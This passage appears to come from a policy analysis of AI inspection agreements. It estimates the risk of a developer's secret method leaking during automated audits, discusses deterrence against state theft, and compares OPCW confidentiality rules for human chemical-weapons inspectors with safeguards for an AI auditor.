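The risks from each inspection may not be independent. If the main danger is a hidden transmitter that works every time, the first inspection carries nearly all the risk, and cancelling the other 49 would barely reduce it.

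The loss is also hard to estimate. The OPCW, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, judges how sensitive information is by the damage that disclosure could cause and the advantage it could give others (OPCW 2008). The developer should count only the damage that the inspection adds. If a rival has a 30% chance of discovering or stealing the method anyway, the added loss is 700 and the threshold rises to about 2.9%.

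Waiting can also reduce the loss. If the method loses half its value each year, an inspection after two years puts 250 at risk, and the developer can accept a probability of up to 8%. But a verifier that waits two years may discover a violation too late to do anything about it.

The benefit may be much larger than 20. If the agreement prevents a catastrophe, the agreement could be worth more than the method, and the developer's country should accept the inspection even if it is certain to lose the secret. The company that owns the method might still object, because it would bear most of the loss while everybody shared the benefit, but its government could compensate it.

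The probability is the hardest of the three numbers to know. About 3,000 test inspections without a leak would be good evidence that the risk of an accidental leak is below 0.1% per inspection. But they would provide little evidence about the risk that a host behaves well during the tests and then copies the code during a real inspection.

### Would fear of being caught be enough?

A verifier that wants the agreement to last has a reason not to steal, because the developer would probably end the inspections if it found out. As with a fine for a leak, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the gain to deter theft. Suppose the method is worth 1,000 to the verifier, and its only penalty is losing an agreement worth 20. Theft would then be worthwhile even if the developer were certain to find out. At Stephenson and colleagues' estimated 4.4% chance of detection, the penalty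 would have to be about 23,000. They assume in their formula that detected thieves gain nothing, but a state that admits the theft still knows the method.

The chance of detection may be below 4.4%, since secret copying is hard to notice and harder to prove. An insider might report the theft, and Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their ways of checking compliance. They note that how well such programmes work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A secret training project takes many people, while one loyal technician could copy 400 KB.

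Even a state that discovers the theft may keep quiet. Coe and Vaynman mention a "disclosure dilemma", in which publishing evidence of cheating makes future cheating harder to catch. A government that learned of the copy from a spy inside the host's agency might decide not to complain, because doing so could expose the spy.

Deterrence, like a contract, works better on a commercial host than on a state. It also gives an honest host a reason to prevent accidents. But a hostile state's promise of severe penalties for theft shouldn't lower a developer's estimate of *p* much.

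### Inspectors who cannot be wiped

Nobody can erase what a human inspector remembers, but states still admit inspectors to chemical plants, under rules that limit what the inspectors collect and whom they tell. The table compares some of the rules in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* with possible equivalents for an AI auditor.

| Rule for human inspectors | Possible equivalent for an AI auditor |
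|---|---|
| They request only the information they need, and make no record of unrelated things they happen to see | A signed plan of permitted operations, with no logs |
| The state gets at least 30 days' notice before a staff member receives clearance for its confidential information | Time to examine the software and weights before the inspection |
| Photographs and plans needed only for one site may stay locked up there | The machines and records stay in the developer's building |
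| The report contains only facts relevant to compliance | A filter that releases one of four answers |
| Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years | No direct equivalent; the host's staff could sign them |

The rules also forbid staff to reveal confidential information after they leave, and the Director-General can discipline offenders and waive their legal immunity in serious cases. But the OPCW is not liable for a breach by its staff, so a company that loses a secret can't expect compensation from it. The rules can't guarantee that every inspector is loyal to the organisation, and Coe and Vaynman point out that some inspectors may be spies.

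In a chemical inspection, a state can point out equipment and documents that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and inspectors must consider its proposals for protecting them. The developer in the running case can't easily do this, because its secret method is part of the training code that the agreement regulates.

The comparison with people still suggests a more realistic standard than perfect deletion. Suppose five human inspectors see the method and each has a 1% chance of ever passing it on. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, the same as for 50 automated inspections that each have a 0.1% chance of leaking it. On these invented figures, the AI auditor is safer in an agreement with fewer than 50 inspections, and the same five people are safer in a longer one, provided that repeat visits don't make them more likely to talk. After a leak,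 the developer could also investigate five named people, whereas with the AI auditor, anyone with access to the host's machines could have copied the file.
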